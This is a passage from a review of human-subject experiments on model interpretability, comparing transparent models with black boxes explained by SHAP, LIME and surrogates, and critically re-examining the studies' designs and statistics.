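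Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's excessive prices for both flats than people who didn't. With the message, people departed further from the model's prices, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Nobody in this experiment had guessed a price beforehand, so anchoring on a guess can't have caused the gap.

### Whether too much information was the cause

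The fourth experiment fits the overload account, but the first two fit it less well. In both, the people who saw two weights had the average estimate closest to the model's mistaken price for the three-bathroom flat. If the amount of detail were the problem, people who saw eight weights should have done worse. Anchoring could explain this result, since the people who saw two weights were the best at guessing the model's price. The fourth experiment removed the anchor but didn't include the eight-feature model, so it can't show whether more weights make errors harder to notice.

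Another possible explanation is that the weights made the price seem justified. Someone who sees that a flat costs $1.5 million because it has three bathrooms at $350,000 each has a reason for the price, and may accept it without asking whether a third bathroom is worth that much in a one-bedroom flat. Without the weights, people have no such reason to set against their doubts. The red message would have counteracted this effect too, because it pointed out the layout and told people to take it into account. The researchers acknowledge that they are limited in what they can say about people's reasoning because they didn't record what people looked at or ask them to think aloud. Tracking eye movements could show whether people who see the weights spend less time looking at the number of bedrooms.

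The evidence for overload is stronger for predicting the model's output, where people shown eight weights did worst. But "overload" could again mean that they overlooked some of the numbers, lost track of the sum, or never tried to work it out. A clearer layout might help with the first problem, a built-in calculator with the second, and a reward for effort with the third.

Other researchers have also blamed overload when extra information didn't help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 70 people in which those given a lot of information performed no better than those given a little. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and a lack of improvement is weaker evidence of overload than a decline. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), a study of house valuation, some less technical participants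 had trouble grasping the factors in a linear explanation. They seem to have struggled with the idea of a factor, so removing a few of the numbers wouldn't have solved the problem.

Extra information can also help people catch errors. In an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people looked for defects with the help of an AI. Those who received explanations overruled 79.1 per cent of its wrong predictions, compared with 65.8 per cent for those who saw only the predictions. They were also slightly more likely to accept its correct ones. So error detection may depend more on where the information directs people's attention than on how much of it they see. A price per bathroom directs attention to the bathrooms, but people could only spot the mistake by comparing the bathrooms with the bedrooms.

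In an earlier version of their paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the weights until users ask for them. They also describe a benefit of transparency that their participants had no chance to show. The researchers saw from the weights that the model put a high value on every extra bathroom, and they designed the three-bathroom flat so that the model would overprice it. Finding this fault in a black box would have been harder. Seeing the two weights made participants less likely to notice the mistake but helped the researchers predict it, perhaps because the researchers were looking for faults and the participants were trying to price a flat.

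### Following a model step by step

A model can be fully visible and still be too laborious to use. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how well people could use three kinds of model by hand when every participant could see the whole model. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best.

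Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The tree was a diagram to follow from top to bottom. The logistic regression was a worksheet with blanks for each multiplication and addition. The neural network had one hidden layer of three units, and its worksheet repeated the same steps for each unit, with one page per layer. The inputs were named with letters and came from invented data, so people couldn't rely on common sense. People first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one case, then its answer after one input was changed. For the second answer, people using the worksheets could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

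| Model | Correct on the original case | Correct on the changed case | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77 per cent | 77 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Logistic regression | 64 per cent | 62 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Neural network | 60 per cent | 54 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Guessing | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |

The decision tree was clearly the easiest to use. On the changed case, answers about the neural network were no better than guessing, within the margin of error. With logistic regression, more than a third of people gave the wrong answer for the original case. This result is more surprising, because researchers usually class logistic regression as a transparent model and the worksheet showed every step.

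Part of the difficulty may have come from the last step. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, as the loan formula does, and then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

output = 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

The answer is yes if the output is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when the total is zero or more. A person who knows this can skip the conversion and just check whether the total is negative. The worksheet instead took people through the full calculation. A display without the conversion would have shown less of the model's arithmetic but would probably have led to more correct answers.

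Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of steps in a calculation could measure how hard a model is to use. They counted every comparison, multiplication and other operation that a computer performs for a given case. In one of their trees, a case that reached its answer after five levels took 17 operations, and one that went down ten levels took 32. The count depends on the case as well as the model, so the same tree can take longer to follow for some applicants than for others.

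People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Slack and colleagues say in their summary that accuracy fell as the number of operations increased, but their detailed results show a clear fall only for decision trees. The other two models showed no clear trend, possibly because their calculations varied less in length. The researchers also suggest that people may struggle with any model that needs more than about 100 operations. The only models of that size in the study were neural networks, so the difficulty could have come from the number of operations, the type of model, or both.

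This kind of test is close to what Lipton meant by a simulatable model, but it measures only part of what people want from understanding. A person could fill in every blank correctly and have no idea which input mattered most. The question about the changed case comes closer to measuring understanding, because people spent much less time on it, so they probably weren't redoing the whole sum. Anyone who understood the logistic regression would have looked up the weight of the changed input, worked out how far the total would move, and checked whether it crossed zero. The score of 62 per cent suggests that many people didn't do this or made a mistake.

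### More detail about a single output

Adding detail to a single-decision explanation doesn't necessarily help either. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, studied a language model that turns a question in English into a database query. For example, it might turn a request for the name of the airport with the code "AKO" into instructions to open the table of airports, find the row with that code and return the name. Ninety-seven students with no programming background saw 30 questions with the results of the model's queries, and judged whether each result was correct.

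One group saw only the model's confidence in its query. A second group also saw which words of the question had influenced the model most. A third group saw the query broken down into steps in plain English, with the confidence, the influential words and the matching part of the database for most of the steps.

| Explanation | Correct judgements | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Seconds per question |
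|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 60.4 per cent | 68.8 per cent | 49.5 per cent | 17 |
| Confidence and influential words | 59.9 per cent | 68.6 per cent | 48.6 per cent | 18 |
| Full steps | 60.9 per cent | 72.8 per cent | 45.3 per cent | 36 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate, although people who saw the full steps took twice as long. The model was right on 17 of the 30 questions, so someone who accepted every result would have scored 57 per cent. The explanations therefore helped little with this task at any level of detail. The confidence score was especially unhelpful, because it was above 95 per cent even when the model was wrong.

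Rai and colleagues favour the middle level. The group that saw the influential words improved during the study and its trust in the model changed the least, while the other two groups got slightly worse. But this group also had the lowest overall accuracy, by a fraction of a point, and each group had just 30 to 35 people. The researchers suggest that the full steps were too much for people without a technical background, and some participants complained that the steps were long and complicated. However, people who saw the full steps tended to be more accurate when they spent longer on a question. The details may have helped those who read them, or more careful people may have both read for longer and made better judgements.

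All three levels concern one output of a model whose workings stayed hidden. Even the full steps described what the query did and explained little about how the network wrote it. The task was also to judge whether the result was right, which a student could do by checking the steps against the question, without learning anything about how the model would handle the next question.

### Graphs of a whole model

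People might be more willing to use a model they understand. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, using an additive model, whose graphs show everything it does. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm's predictions, even when it predicts better than they do. In a 2018 study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions slightly. Bohlen and colleagues repeated that study with a new task and also tested whether seeing the model's workings would have a similar effect.

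The 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, using the temperature, humidity, wind speed, weather, time of day and type of day. All of them learned that the model was wrong by 80 bikes on average. About half also saw a graph for each of the six inputs. Some participants then had to choose between using the model for all 20 of their predictions and relying on their own judgement. If they chose the model, some had to accept its predictions unchanged, and others could adjust each one by up to 50 bikes. The remaining participants saw all the model's predictions and could change them as much as they liked.

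Being able to adjust the predictions raised the share of people who chose the model from 51.1 to 73.9 per cent. The share was 63.9 per cent among people who saw the graphs and 60.2 per cent among those who didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The average error was 108.8 bikes with the graphs and 115.9 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant either. The error was lower with the graphs under all three rules about adjustments, so there may be a small real benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably.

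The experiment didn't test whether people understood the graphs or whether they looked at them closely. The graphs appeared before the choice and not beside each prediction, so anyone who wanted to use them later had to remember six curves. The average error is also hard to interpret as a sign of understanding. People who accepted the model without adjustments received its predictions, so part of a group's error depended on how many people did this. Those who rejected the model could still have learned about bike rentals from its graphs, for instance that demand peaks at certain hours, and used this in their own predictions.

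## Experiments that compare transparent models with explained black boxes

In the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who couldn't see the model were shown its predictions without explanations. Rudin and the defenders of post-hoc explanations disagree about a different comparison, between a transparent model and a black box with explanations. Few researchers have tested this. Most of those who did used a real black box, so their two groups had different models as well as different information about them.

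### School staff, property workers and four models

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) came closest to a direct test in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They surveyed 168 people who worked in US schools and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing. The school staff saw models that predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year of high school. The property workers saw models that predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

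Each person saw an interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear model) and a random forest (with or without SHAP explanations), in random order. For every model, people read its purpose and how important each feature was overall. The forest without SHAP came with only this information. People also saw a diagram of the tree or the linear model's formula and cutoff, and those given SHAP explanations saw charts of how much each feature contributed to single decisions.

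For each model, people then predicted the output for one student or house and picked the model's most important feature from a list of five. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was. The table gives p-values for the differences between interpretable models and black boxes. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

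| Measure | School staff | Property workers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Naming the most important feature | 0.087 | 0.108 |
| Self-reported understanding | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported confusion | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference on either task and conclude that interpretable models were no easier to understand than black boxes. In their discussion, they extend this conclusion to all four measures, but three of the eight p-values are below 0.05. Both groups found the interpretable models more confusing, and the property workers also felt they understood these models less well.

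### How the tree diagram misled people

Combining the four models into two kinds hides large differences between them. The paper's appendix counts how many people chose each feature as the most important. In the table below, the most popular answer counts as correct for every model except the property tree. That answer was the first-year grade for students and the building's grade for houses.

| Model | School staff who were right | Property workers who were right |
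|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78 per cent) | at most 30 of 76 (39 per cent) |
| Linear model | 72 of 77 (94 per cent) | 71 of 84 (85 per cent) |
| Random forest alone | 60 of 69 (87 per cent) | 45 of 72 (63 per cent) |
| Random forest with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96 per cent) | 75 of 88 (85 per cent) |

People did about equally well with the linear formula and with SHAP, and worst with the tree. Sixteen of the school staff who saw the tree chose the mother's education or the quality of family relationships. Only one of the 237 answers about the other three models was either of these. The property workers who saw the tree split mainly between living area (30 people), area above ground (24) and the building's grade (20), so most were wrong whichever answer was correct.

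Bell and colleagues explain that people tended to choose the feature at the top of the tree or one near the bottom, even though they had already read which features mattered most. People can easily mistake the top feature for the most important one, but a feature that appears lower down in several branches can matter more overall.

The wording of the question may also have made the tree look worse than it was. People saw one student's details and the model's output, but the question was about the most important feature for the whole model. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people answered for the individual student instead. Someone who followed that student's path down the tree and named the feature that settled the result would have been marked wrong, even though the answer was sensible for that student. This confusion lowered the SHAP group's scores less, because the top feature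 in a SHAP chart was almost always the top feature overall.

The tree did better when people had to predict an output. Property workers predicted the tree's output significantly better than that of the linear model (p = 0.002) or the plain forest, which came with no explanation of its decisions (p < 0.001). They did slightly better with SHAP than with the tree, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.092). Among the school staff, none of the other three models differed significantly from the tree, and people scored highest with the plain forest, which had been well behind the tree in the property survey.

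Other research also suggests that no readable format is always best. In *Rules or Weights?*, 340 people used a surrogate linear model, a surrogate tree or both to predict the outputs of small neural networks. The linear weights helped most with a model of wine quality, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with a model of mushroom edibility, where the effects weren't linear. People also found the tree's rules harder to remember than to read. The ranking of the models in the surveys by Bell and colleagues might therefore have been different with another pair of datasets.

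### How much the null result shows

A non-significant difference isn't evidence that two things are equal. Since each participant saw one model of each kind, Bell and colleagues' test depends on the people who were right about one model and wrong about the other. For predicting the output, the published figures imply that 33 of the 160 people in the analysis fit this description. Twenty were right only about the black box and 13 only about the interpretable model, so the share of people who were right was about 4 percentage points higher for the black box.

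By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from an 11-point advantage for black boxes to a 3-point advantage for interpretable models, so a large benefit from interpretable models on this task is unlikely. But people who guess on a yes-or-no question are right about half the time, so the gap in knowledge could be about twice the gap in scores.

The test statistic and p-value for predicting the output are also identical in the two surveys, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. The p-value of 0.108 for naming the most important feature of a property model doesn't fit the counts in the appendix, where 120 people were right about the black boxes and at most 101 about the interpretable models. With the published test statistic, a gap of 19 people would give a p-value of about 0.008, a significant advantage for black boxes. The same calculation for the school survey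 gives exactly the published 0.087. The black boxes' advantage in the property survey comes from the poor results for the tree, since property workers did as well with the linear model as with SHAP.

The design also limits what the surveys can show about the two kinds of disclosure. Everyone read how important each feature was overall, and the list of features used darker colours for the more important ones. People shown the plain forest therefore had a whole-model explanation too, and the SHAP group had both kinds. Everyone could also see the answer to the second question, which therefore partly tested whether the extra material distracted people from it.

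For each model, each person answered only one question of each type, about one of four cases. With so few cases, the scores depend heavily on which students and houses the researchers picked. A SHAP chart can also reveal the output if it explains the same case that people have to predict.

Bell and colleagues suggest that information overload explains part of the result. In the school survey, 41 of the 77 people who saw the linear formula rated it at least 4 out of 5 for confusion, as did 35 of 91 with SHAP, 22 of 83 with the tree and 14 of 69 with the plain forest. Confused people were much worse at predicting the output, except with the plain forest. Among people who weren't confused, those with more information did better.

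This pattern fits overload but doesn't establish it as the cause. People rated their confusion after answering the questions, so some may have called the model confusing because they had struggled to predict its output. The researchers varied the amount of information only for the forest, and the results were mixed. In the school survey, people with the SHAP charts predicted the forest's output less well than people without them, but in the property survey they predicted it better.

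### Knowing what a model does

Bell and colleagues conclude more broadly that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works. They compare this with knowing how to operate a television without knowing how it produces a picture. This is close to the functional understanding that Hatherley and colleagues defend in medicine.

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views, describes two studies in which participants wanted to understand the output but had no interest in the model itself. One doctor said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works."

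The claim is plausible, but the surveys support it only weakly. School staff know a lot about which students fail. The forest was correct for 87 per cent of the students, so someone who could judge the students well would often have predicted its output without knowing anything about the model. A control group that saw only the students' details, like the one in the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, would have shown how well people could predict the output using common sense alone.

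The comparison with a television also leaves out that people learn to use one by pressing buttons and seeing what happens. The people in these surveys couldn't change a student's grade and see how the prediction changed, and a refused loan applicant usually can't test changes to their application either. Even someone who doesn't care how a model works needs a way to find out what it does in cases they haven't seen. They might learn this from a formula, a set of explanations or a chance to experiment.

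### Following advice about students' grades

Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020), in *Are you sure?*, also compared a readable model with a black box, but they measured how far people followed the model's advice. They recruited 80 people online and divided them into four groups of 20. Everyone predicted the final grades of five Portuguese students, on a scale of 0 to 20, using 14 facts about each student, such as study time, absences and health. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. People earned more for more accurate predictions.

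The first group had a linear model, with the characteristics that raised grades shown in green and those that lowered them in red. The other three groups had a random forest. One saw only its predictions, and another saw a LIME explanation of each prediction. The last group saw explanations for three representative students, meant to convey how the forest worked as a whole.

| What people had | Average error before advice | Average error after advice | Weight given to the advice |
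|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 6.48 | 5.12 | 0.59 |
| Forest alone | 6.32 | 4.51 | 0.42 |
| Forest with LIME | 6.01 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Forest with three explained students | 6.12 | 3.93 | 0.55 |

The last column gives the weight of advice, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured (1 means adopting the model's prediction). The people with the linear model made the largest errors after receiving advice, but this doesn't show that they understood it less, because their advice was worse. The linear model's predictions were off by 4.64 points on average, and the forest's by 2.90. The researchers also told people how accurate their model was, which could have affected how much they trusted it.

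The weights are more informative. People moved their answers about as far towards the linear model's predictions as towards the explained forest's, and less far towards those of the forest without explanations. Burkart and colleagues report that the unexplained forest's weight was significantly lower than the other three. But differences this small would not normally be significant with 20 people in a group. The researchers appear to have counted each person's five answers as if five different people had given them, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

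Burkart and colleagues also conclude that people used explanations of single decisions more than the whole-model explanation, but the weights of 0.56 and 0.55 don't support this. The whole-model explanation was a set of three explained decisions, so it was quite unlike a formula or a tree. All four groups rated their explanations about equally useful, between 5.35 and 5.55 out of 7, including the group whose forest came with no explanation.

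Participants didn't have to predict what a model would do, so a person could have followed the linear model because its reasons seemed sensible, without being able to apply them to a sixth student. The experiment suggests that having an explanation makes people more willing to take advice, and that it matters little whether the explanation comes from a transparent model or from LIME.

### Data scientists looking for faults

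In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who build models for a living. The study compared an additive model with a black box made of many small decision trees and explained with SHAP. Both models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and both were right about 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company, six using the additive model and five using SHAP. They had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the models predicted unusually high incomes at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned this. One participant using the additive model noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

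Being able to see the whole additive model did not ensure that people questioned it. There were six problems to find, including whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work and how much people could learn from a few misclassified cases. Participants found 2.5 on average, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half used the additive model and the rest used SHAP. In each group, some people saw the real charts and others saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. Everyone answered four multiple-choice questions about the charts, such as which feature ranked third.

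People with the additive model answered more questions correctly, felt more confident that they understood the charts and found the work less demanding. All three differences were significant with both the real and the rearranged charts. With the rearranged charts, those with the additive model were also more doubtful that the model was reasonable. Of the larger comparisons, this one most clearly favours a transparent model.

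This result only shows how well people read the charts, though. A person could find the third-ranked feature without being able to predict the model's output for anyone. The two tools also drew their charts differently, which may account for some of the advantage. One data scientist using SHAP complained of needing calipers to read the sizes off its chart for a single decision.

Both groups saw a ranking of features for the whole model, a graph for a single feature and an explanation of a single prediction, so the experiment also didn't compare seeing a whole model with seeing an explanation of one decision. The additive model's graphs showed its actual calculation, while the SHAP charts summarised the behaviour of a model that people couldn't read.

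Most participants did not understand either tool's charts well. Only 5.6 per cent accurately described what the scores meant on the chart explaining a single prediction, and 1.9 per cent did so for each of the other two types of chart. About half had no correct idea of what the scores meant, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the real incomes. Most participants still considered the model ready to use. Those with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model.

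Kaur and colleagues would have preferred to use SHAP to explain the additive model itself, so that both groups had the same model, but the calculations would have taken too long. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) makes a similar comparison without users, applying SHAP and LIME to a transparent model and checking whether they recover its true ranking of features.

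SHAP put about 86 per cent of pairs of features in the right order with 25 samples, and about 94 per cent with 500. LIME never got above about 81 per cent, and its ten most important features included only about six of the true ten. Someone who read that LIME ranking perfectly would still be wrong about which features matter most to the model. In an experiment with a real black box, researchers can't easily separate this kind of error from a reader's own mistakes, because nobody knows the true ranking.

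### The same model with a diagram or with SHAP

*Outcome-Explorer* (2021) describes an experiment that did keep the model the same. Eighteen people without machine learning expertise used two displays, one for a model of house prices and the other for a model of diabetes. One display showed the model as a diagram, with arrows from each factor to the factors it influenced. The other hid the model and showed two SHAP charts, one of the features' overall importance and one of their contributions to the current prediction. With both displays, people could change the inputs and see the new prediction.

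The task was to reach a target, such as lowering the price of a house in an old dataset from $35,000 to $25,000, with as few and as small changes as possible. Some inputs affected the price only through other factors. For example, the model calculated property tax partly from how industrial the area was. If a user set the tax by hand, changing the amount of industry could no longer affect the price through the tax. The diagram showed this by blurring the arrows that no longer applied, and SHAP by giving industry a contribution of zero.

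| Measure | Diagram of the model | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to inputs that had no effect | 3.00 | 5.68 |
| Changes to all inputs | 10.21 | 12.74 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | 6.11 | 4.34 |

People wasted 47 per cent fewer changes with the diagram than with SHAP, a significant difference. With SHAP, they could see which inputs contributed zero but kept changing them. Some thought an input might start to matter later or influence the price through another factor. These guesses were reasonable, because an input that contributes zero in one case may still have an effect in another.

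This is good evidence that people can learn something from a diagram of a model that they can't learn from a list of contributions. But the study was small, and its main measure counted a mistake that the diagram was well suited to prevent. The total number of changes people made and the time they took to reach the target didn't differ significantly between the displays. People seem to have used the diagram to experiment more with the inputs that did matter, which may have taught them something. They trusted the model about equally with either display.

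### Clinicians and newer comparisons

More recent comparisons rely mostly on ratings. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) asked ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to assess predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed to be admitted. The transparent model was a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Leonelli recommends for decisions about benefits. The black box was a large collection of decision trees. It came with two explanations of each decision, a SHAP chart and a small decision tree fitted to similar patients.

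Each doctor saw all three explanations for ten patients and rated, from 1 to 6, how easy each was to understand and how much it helped with the decision. SHAP got the highest ratings on both questions and the Bayesian network got the lowest. SHAP was also the most popular choice overall, though infectious disease specialists preferred it 72 per cent of the time and emergency doctors only 44 per cent.

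Two of the doctors thought aloud while they worked. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart, 20 to 30 seconds on the network and more than 30 on the small tree. They often skipped the network because they found it hard to understand. The researchers suggest that their training video may not have explained the network well enough.

These ratings show which explanations the doctors liked, but nobody tested whether the doctors could predict what either model would do. The doctors also don't seem to have been critical of the explanations they liked. The researchers had chosen patients so that half of the predictions were wrong, yet the doctors agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions. They gave their verdict after seeing all three explanations, so the experiment can't show whether any one explanation encouraged them to agree. For two of the 50 patients, the small tree also contradicted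 the black box it was explaining, an example of the mismatch Rudin warns about.

*B-cos LM* (2025) found the opposite preference with language models. Five people rated explanations from a network redesigned to make its calculations easier to explain, alongside three kinds of post-hoc explanation for an ordinary network. They found the redesigned network's explanations easier to understand and agreed with them more. But they saw an explanation of only one output at a time, and the redesigned network was still far too large for anyone to read.

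A condition called "white-box" does not always use a transparent model. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) compared "black-box" and "white-box" assistance for eight specialists who mark brief awakenings in recordings of sleep. Both versions used the same neural network, but the white-box version added post-hoc explanations and information about the network's confidence. When the specialists used the assistance to check work they had already done, they performed about 30 per cent better at finding these events with the white-box version than with the black-box version. This result supports explaining a black box, but it does not show how the specialists would have done with a model they could read.

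## Experiments on whether explanations of single decisions teach people the model

A refused applicant usually gets one explanation, but a loan officer might read forty in a day. If each one reveals a little about the model, the officer could learn to predict its decisions without seeing the formula. Günther and colleagues proved that for very flexible models, even a large collection of single-decision explanations may not limit what the model could decide in other cases. But people can make good guesses without being certain, and many real models are simpler than the theory's worst cases, so it takes experiments to find out how much people learn.

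### Sixteen explained cases

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the networks' outputs twice, first without help from explanations and then with it.

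Besides LIME and anchors, the researchers tried prototypes. In this method, a specially built network classifies each case by the stored example it most resembles and shows that example to the user. Another method, Decision Boundary, listed one at a time the edits that would turn the case into one with the opposite output. A composite method combined all four. The table shows how many percentage points the students gained or lost.

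| | Text | Tables | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy before explanations** | 62.7 per cent | 70.7 per cent | 69.7 per cent | 63.1 per cent |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

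The first two columns group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test. Only LIME's 11.3-point gain on tables and the prototypes' 9.5-point gain in counterfactual simulation were statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise; the 95 per cent interval for LIME's gain, for example, runs from about 2 to 20 points. Only about four students tried each method on each type of data, so the experiment could easily have missed real benefits. But with 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

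Forward simulation is the better test of whether students had learned the model, because they had to apply what they remembered to new cases. None of the five methods clearly improved scores on this test, and three lowered them slightly. In counterfactual simulation, students could look at the explanation of the original case while predicting the output for an altered version, so the prototypes' gain on that test may show only that students could use an explanation in front of them. LIME's gain on tabular data was measured across both tests combined, so it doesn't show how much students retained.

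One of the film reviews shows why an accurate explanation may be of little help. The network classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It switched to negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human". The original sentence's anchor was "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the new one. LIME listed all three replaced words, but their weights were too small to suggest that the output would flip. Only 7 of the 13 predictions were right.

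Combining the methods didn't clearly help either. On tabular data, students rated the combined method 5.1 out of 7 for showing why the network had reached its output, second only to LIME, but their accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points with it.

### Rewriting hotel reviews

Arora and colleagues gave people much more to learn from in their hotel-review experiment. Each of the 173 participants guessed the classifier's output on 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, and edited each review after guessing. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 texts. Most groups also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the output, but only in the practice reviews.

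Some participants worked with a linear model that gave each word a weight, and the highlights showed the model's actual weights for the words in the review. The rest worked with BERT, a neural network for processing text. One BERT group saw highlights from LIME, and another saw highlights from Integrated Gradients.

Two other groups saw explanations based on a surrogate, a linear model trained to reproduce BERT's predictions on about 13,700 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. The surrogate's fidelity was 88.2 per cent. One group saw highlights based on the surrogate's weights. The other saw these highlights and a list of the surrogate's top words, 20 for "genuine" and 20 for "fake".

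| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Verdicts reversed in practice | Verdicts reversed in the test | Fall in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear model** | | | | |
| None | 53.1 per cent | 8.2 per cent | 15.0 per cent | 5.9 points |
| The model's weights | 54.5 per cent | 36.7 per cent | 16.0 per cent | 8.9 points |
| **BERT** | | | | |
| None | 57.1 per cent | 15.0 per cent | 12.4 per cent | 9.2 points |
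| LIME | 56.4 per cent | 14.4 per cent | 7.7 per cent | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 per cent | 23.6 per cent | 13.6 per cent | 10.4 points |
| The surrogate's weights | 60.5 per cent | 32.2 per cent | 21.3 per cent | 14.9 points |
| The surrogate's weights and top words | 55.7 per cent | 40.6 per cent | 31.6 per cent | 23.6 points |

No explanation made people significantly better at guessing the verdict on a new review. Every group did only a little better than chance, including the people who had seen the linear model's own weights.

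The differences were larger when people edited the text. With the linear model, people who could see the highlights during practice reversed more than four times as many verdicts as the control group. In the test, without the highlights, they reversed almost the same share as the control group. Integrated Gradients also helped people reverse BERT's verdicts during practice, but that advantage nearly disappeared in the test. People could use these highlights while they had them but seem to have learned little that they could apply later.

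The paper is inconsistent about whether the linear model's weights had any lasting effect. In the text, people who had seen them lowered the model's confidence by 3.0 points more than the control group, a difference reported as significant at the 0.05 level. In the regression table, the difference is 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and is significant only at the 0.1 level. Since this interval includes zero, the table's weaker claim is safer. The extra 5 points from the surrogate's weights alone are also significant only at the 0.1 level. Only the combination of weights and top words had a clear effect in the test. It lowered BERT's confidence by about 14 points more than no explanation did, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9.

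### Why a list of words helped

All the BERT groups worked with the same model, so differences between models can't explain this result. The people who saw LIME explanations didn't ignore them either. The first word they replaced in a review was among the most strongly highlighted fifth of words 67 per cent of the time. But changing the words that LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than changing those highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the surrogate.

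A LIME weight only describes what a word does in one review. To learn about BERT in general, a person would have to remember the highlights from 20 reviews and work out which words had a consistent effect, and some of the highlighted words might never appear in the test. People given the surrogate's word list did not have to generalise in this way, because the surrogate has a single weight for each word, estimated from thousands of reviews, and the list shows the 40 words with the largest weights.

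This supports giving people whole-model information even when the model's internals can't be inspected. The surrogate was built from BERT's outputs alone, without reading its weights. People could lower BERT's confidence with only a rough idea of which words it associated with each verdict.

The list could also give people words to add to a review, while highlights can only mark words already in it. In the test, 18 per cent of the insertions contained a word from the list, even though people could no longer see it. But no group saw a list of the words that LIME highlighted most often across many reviews, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the surrogate and how much from summarising a lot of evidence in a form that people could remember.

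The experiment also didn't test the full advantage of a transparent model. People who worked with the linear model saw its weights only for the words in each review. They might have done much better if they had also seen a list of the model's top words.

Knowing the top words didn't help people guess BERT's verdicts, even though it helped them change its confidence. Arora and colleagues designed the editing task to detect this kind of partial understanding.

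### Surrogates as a middle way

A company could publish a surrogate and keep using its black box, but Rudin's objection would still apply, because people wouldn't know in which cases the two models' predictions differ. In the study by Arora and colleagues, the surrogate's prediction differed from BERT's on about one review in eight.

Disagreements between the surrogate and BERT were a much smaller problem in this experiment than people's difficulty in learning from the surrogate. Someone who could apply all the surrogate's weights perfectly would have predicted BERT's verdict about 88 per cent of the time, assuming its fidelity was similar on the test reviews. Participants managed about 56 to 60 per cent. A more faithful surrogate would have made little difference to people who couldn't simulate the one they had. The disagreements would matter far more to an auditor who can run the surrogate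 on a computer.

Disagreements between a model and the formula used to explain it would also matter to people affected by its decisions. Suppose a bank used a neural network and published a formula that agreed with it for 88 per cent of applicants. If the network refused someone whom the formula accepted, the formula would explain an acceptance to a person who had been refused. The bank could check every case and warn people when the two disagreed, but those people would then need another explanation.

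The hotel experiment also shows why companies might not want to publish even a good surrogate. People who write fake reviews for a living would find the list of words as useful as the participants did.

### Learning from explanations with fewer inputs

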